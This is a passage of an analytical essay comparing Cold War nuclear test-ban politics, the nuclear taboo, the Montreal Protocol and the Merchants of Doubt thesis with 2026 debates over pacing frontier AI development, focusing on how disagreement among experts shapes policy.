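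Supporters of a restriction can also narrow it until the objectors accept it. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, and California's second AI bill left out the shutdown rule. Narrowing a proposal brings agreement sooner, but it can remove the pressure to restrict the rest. The 1963 treaty ended most fallout, and a comprehensive treaty did not follow until 1996. The 1963 treaty was also the first ban on testing a weapon that any government had accepted, and Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that it strengthened the belief that nuclear weapons were different from all others.

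### Why the test ban took so long

In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, the historian Benjamin Greene makes the strongest case that scientific advice mattered. In Greene's account, as summarised in Snead's (2008) review, Eisenhower wanted a ban from at least 1954, but Strauss kept almost every dissenting opinion from him until 1957. After that he heard from scientists who also wanted a ban, but they and the laboratories never reached a consensus, and without one he could not form a coherent negotiating strategy. Greene also blames Eisenhower for failing to lead decisively.

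The timing fits this account, since Eisenhower brought new advisers into the White House late in 1957 and offered to suspend tests the following summer. But other pressures pushed him the same way. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). In August, when advisers who favoured testing reported enthusiastically on the latest weapons, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was more powerful. Tannenwald quotes the remark as evidence that the public forced the halt. The new advisers, the Soviet offer and the protests all came within a year, so nobody can say with confidence which was decisive.

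Greene's account also makes Eisenhower look oddly helpless. The bookseller Powell's quotes a reviewer in *Technology and Culture* who expected the book to be controversial for what it implies about Eisenhower's control over his own administration. Eisenhower had heard Rabi's opinion by 1956 and could have asked for more like it. Although he had appointed Strauss himself, he warned in his farewell address of January 1961 that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

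The Soviet Union had its own reasons to resist inspection. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow rejected it within two weeks, according to CNA. The Geneva experts began to argue about earthquakes three years later, so the American scientists' dispute did not create the Soviet fear of spies.

The dispute among American experts affected how much inspection Washington asked for. By the winter of 1962–63 the two governments were only a few inspections a year apart. Washington might have settled for Khrushchev's figure if American experts had agreed that few tests could escape detection. Khrushchev could also have accepted Washington's figure, despite the experts' dispute, if he had feared inspectors less.

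By March 1960 the American and Soviet governments had accepted the idea of a treaty with a threshold for underground tests, and their leaders were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, an article on the agencies behind the 1963 treaty, says this halted the talks. The delegations returned to Geneva but achieved little before Eisenhower left office. The scientists had not become more divided between March and May, so their split cannot explain the failure that year.

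Even a treaty signed in Paris would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress had their own military reasons to distrust a ban, although they readily quoted Teller. Kennedy won over enough of them in 1963 by promising safeguards, without having to change Teller's mind.

Teller and his critics disagreed in 1957, 1960 and 1963, so their disagreement alone cannot explain why a treaty came in 1963. Tannenwald points to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which helped convince the American and Soviet governments that neither could make itself safe alone.

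The best evidence that the split mattered is that the 1963 treaty banned the tests experts agreed they could detect and left out underground tests, about which they disagreed. However, only underground tests seemed to need inspectors on Soviet soil, so the Soviet fear of spies would have produced the same treaty. Seismologists had largely solved the detection problem by the late 1960s, but a comprehensive ban took almost thirty more years. By then its opponents were arguing about the reliability of old warheads instead. The dispute over detection therefore probably did more to limit the 1963 treaty than to delay it.

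### What stands in the way of limits on AI

Donald Trump's main objection to slowing AI development is that China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article that shares its title with the AI employees' letter. China's foreign ministry called the American appeals for a slowdown fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Amodei's essay had proposed an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments, but it also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that pacing was meant to preserve the American lead.

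John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. Agreement among scientists would not create that trust. A smaller measure, such as the joint warning system for AI incidents that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted, may be easier.

Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Amazon said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety, and declined to support an industry-wide slowdown, Financial Express reported. Germany's digital ministry did not consider a halt viable for Europe. French finance minister Roland Lescure wanted to speed up development so that Europe would depend less on American companies. A country that thinks it is behind has a reason to refuse a pause even if it believes the warnings.

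If LeCun and Ng announced that they had been wrong about extinction, Trump would still want to beat China, and Lescure would still want European models. But Trump also told reporters that people were stoking fears about things "that won't happen", which would be harder to say if no eminent scientist agreed with him.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited expert opinion as her reason for supporting pacing. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly disagreed, so the developers were less united than she suggested. Since she used their apparent agreement to justify a new norm, a more visible split could plausibly have made her hesitate. But this was only one statement, from the head of an institution that already regulated AI.

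Officials can also support limits without deciding whether AI could cause extinction. Senator Mark Warner rejected much of the talk of doom but still wanted Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of 2026. Disagreement among scientists can matter a good deal for domestic laws like his, as it did when California politicians cited Fei-Fei Li against SB 1047. But rivalry and distrust are more serious obstacles to a joint slowdown with China than scientific disagreement is.

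### The norm against using nuclear weapons

In the 1950s the American government tried and failed to stop a norm against using nuclear weapons from forming. By the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to reduce the "moral stigma" of atomic weapons. At a National Security Council meeting that October, Dulles said that the United States must somehow remove the taboo on using them. The same month Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. In October 1957 Dulles wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that recent tests suggested weapons could be made whose destruction and radiation would be largely confined to their targets. Three months later, in the same journal, Teller argued for small weapons and limited nuclear wars.

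Tannenwald traces the failure to several causes. Truman had put the bomb under a civilian agency rather than the military. In 1948 a UN commission placed atomic weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, along with poison gas and germs. Protest movements spread information about radiation that officials were trying to suppress. Soviet propaganda also contributed, because it matched what many people already felt. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike set a precedent, as the Joint Chiefs had feared after the Korean War. By 1958 Eisenhower and Dulles had conceded that people still saw even small nuclear weapons as different.

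The norm later stopped other projects that Teller's side favoured. In the talks that led to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the AEC wanted to permit peaceful explosions, while the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to count every nuclear explosive as a weapon. The United States gave up its peaceful explosions in 1974, partly because they were impractical and dirty. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument against them was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

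Something similar happened to the neutron bomb, a small weapon that releases more radiation and less blast. Supporters could defend it as less destructive, the same argument others had made for the clean bomb. Opponents feared that a weapon that seemed more usable would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. After protests in 1977 and 1978, Carter decided not to build it.

This history weakens the claim that eminent opponents can stall a norm, but the norm against using nuclear weapons differs from a test ban. It required governments only to keep refraining from something, so it grew stronger with each year of non-use, without signatures or inspectors. A test ban or an AI slowdown requires people to stop something they are already doing, so delay helps the opponents. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the restraint is mainly moral and calls it a tradition based on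 prudence, including the fear of setting a precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt bound by one.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and air conditioning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research and monitoring but did not restrict CFCs. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production.

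Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed to a Senate committee how little anyone had proved (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. European governments opposed controls, and company executives sat on some of their delegations. Benedick's team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. DuPont, the American chemical company, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*).

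In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery spurred governments to add controls. Benedick recalls that during the talks most scientists still considered the ozone hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models. Both accounts can be true, since an alarming discovery can make governments more willing to act before anyone knows its cause. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an international panel showed that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for the hole. DuPont then announced that it would stop making the main CFCs, so evidence did change the company's position.

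By 1987 the experts were not deeply split, so Benedick's testimony doesn't show that governments can ignore a split among experts. He calls international scientific consensus "essential". About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment that gave the negotiators a common body of data. They agreed on the measurements and on how much they did not know. Most of the organised doubt came from producers. Montreal therefore shows that governments can act on uncertain science when the experts agree on how uncertain it is.

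The treaty had other advantages. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Governments could also tighten or loosen the controls as expert panels reported new findings, so negotiators did not have to settle the science first. Roger Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that newspapers printed very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments developed much of the policy. He suggests that the lack of public conflict may have helped. That is plausible for the early work, but the binding controls came after the alarm over Antarctic ozone loss.

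### *Merchants of Doubt*

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a handful of physicists, mostly retired and many with careers in weapons work, helped delay American action on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. The main figures were Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, and Teller also appears. They often worked outside their own fields, and used their reputations and contacts to make settled questions look open. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists were committed Cold Warriors who opposed regulation because they saw it as a step towards socialism.

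Four historians reviewed the book in *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, 2011), and all admired it. Neil Maher accepted that the physicists had delayed action, but could not tell why they succeeded. Their credentials seemed to matter most in one dispute, political connections in another and corporate money in a third. He also asked why these disputes occurred mainly in the United States. Ronald Doel wanted a fuller account of motives, and Mark Carey objected that politics and money also influence the scientists on the other side.

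Spencer Weart compares two cases from 1983. Nierenberg helped to soften the summary of a report on acid rain, but it made little difference because journalists still saw that the panel wanted immediate action. He also chaired a panel on global warming whose summary played down the danger, and Weart thinks that summary had important political consequences. Nierenberg took much the same approach both times, with different results, so an eminent doubter's influence must depend on something else as well. Weart adds that Oreskes and Conway could not prove that Nierenberg had deliberately distorted the climate report, and Nierenberg's son has publicly disputed their account of it.

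Oreskes and Conway write that the long gaps between settled science and action are "prima facie empirical evidence that doubt-mongering worked". This is weak evidence on its own, because industry lobbying, cost and indifference also cause long gaps. They make a stronger point in their reply to the reviewers. They found no coordinated corporate campaign against carbon rules before 1989, six years after Nierenberg's report, so corporate money does not explain why he wrote it.

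Their conclusion does not easily apply to test bans or AI, because they describe a few outsiders who disputed what most experts in a field agreed on. Teller knew as much about bomb design as his opponents did. AI Impacts' surveys show that AI researchers are divided over extinction risk, so LeCun could be wrong without having manufactured a controversy.

### Physicists in 1957 and AI researchers in 2026

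The two groups of scientists have different interests and work under different conditions.

| | Nuclear tests, 1957 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the laboratories | Government contractors, whose leaders mostly want to go on testing | Private companies, whose leaders disagree about pacing |
| Who could gain from limits | A country that is ahead in weapons | Companies that are ahead, if rivals have to slow down too |
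| Who could lose | Laboratories that depend on tests | Chipmakers and companies trying to catch up |
| Visible harm | Sick islanders and fishermen, radioactive material in milk | Break-ins by AI agents, with no precedent for extinction |
| What outsiders can check | Explosions in the air, but not all of those underground | Where large data centres are, but not easily what they compute |
| Who keeps the secrets | Governments | Mainly companies |

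The two cases differ most in where the people who build the technology stand on restrictions. In 1957 Lawrence and Teller argued against limits that would have hurt their own laboratory. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for pacing, while Huang, whose company sells them chips, and LeCun, who is building an alternative to their models, object. Officials in 1957 could suspect the opponents of protecting their laboratory, but officials in 2026 can suspect both sides of protecting their own interests.

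Huang argues that the companies asking for a slowdown want relief from laws that already make them liable for harm. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, considers the warnings responsible rather than self-interested, though he has a stake too. One test of the warnings is what each company will give up before its rivals do. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators into its offices whatever others did, which could embarrass it but does not slow it down. OpenAI lost time when it paused after its security failures, but the pauses followed its own mistakes.

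Secrecy may weaken the critics more now than it did during the test-ban debate. Rabi and Bethe opposed testing and had access to classified information, so they could challenge Teller on the details. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all work outside the companies with the most capable models, as do most officials. In the 1950s Strauss could limit what the President heard, but the government owned the information. Today the government would first have to get it from the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do for AI some of what on-site inspectors would have done for a test ban. The evaluators would have much wider access than the inspectors, but so far that access depends on the companies' consent.

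Nobody can yet measure progress towards a loss of control over AI the way scientists measured strontium-90 in milk, or show that a slowdown of a given length would prevent it. People who want AI limits therefore have a heavier burden of proof than Pauling did.

Some parts of the comparison still hold. Officials in both periods had to choose between experts whose technical claims they could not check. Testing and AI development continued while they decided, which helped those who opposed limits. Opponents also offered attractive reasons to continue, such as clean bombs and peaceful explosions in the nuclear debate and medical and economic benefits in the AI debate. Both sides suspected a foreign rival of wanting limits for its own advantage. The picture of laboratory chiefs united against their critics does not hold, and neither does any rule based on it that officials should simply distrust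 the people who build the technology.

### What dissent contributes

Sceptics have sometimes improved the policies they opposed. Teller and Latter were right that the Geneva experts of 1958 had overstated how well nuclear tests could be detected. A treaty based on those estimates could have collapsed the first time monitors recorded a tremor they couldn't explain. Pressure from sceptics such as Teller and Latter helped produce Project Vela, whose research improved the monitoring that a later ban would need.

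AI sceptics have made useful corrections too. Companies can repair the sandboxes LeCun criticised, whatever they believe about extinction, and legislators can write rules that do not depend on the probabilities Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Agreement among experts can also hide mistakes. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the Antarctic ozone hole for years without raising an alarm, because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The British team hesitated to publish its own measurements because they seemed too fantastic. The experts who agreed had underestimated the danger, and a little more attention to contradictory readings would have revealed it sooner.

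Dissent helps most when the dissenters say what would change their minds. DuPont gave up its position when the evidence came in. If York was right about Teller, no seismologist could have satisfied Teller. The effects of delay also matter. The years spent improving detection did relatively little harm once tests had moved underground and the fallout had mostly stopped. Companies keep training more capable AI systems while researchers argue, so a similar delay could do much more harm if the warnings are right.
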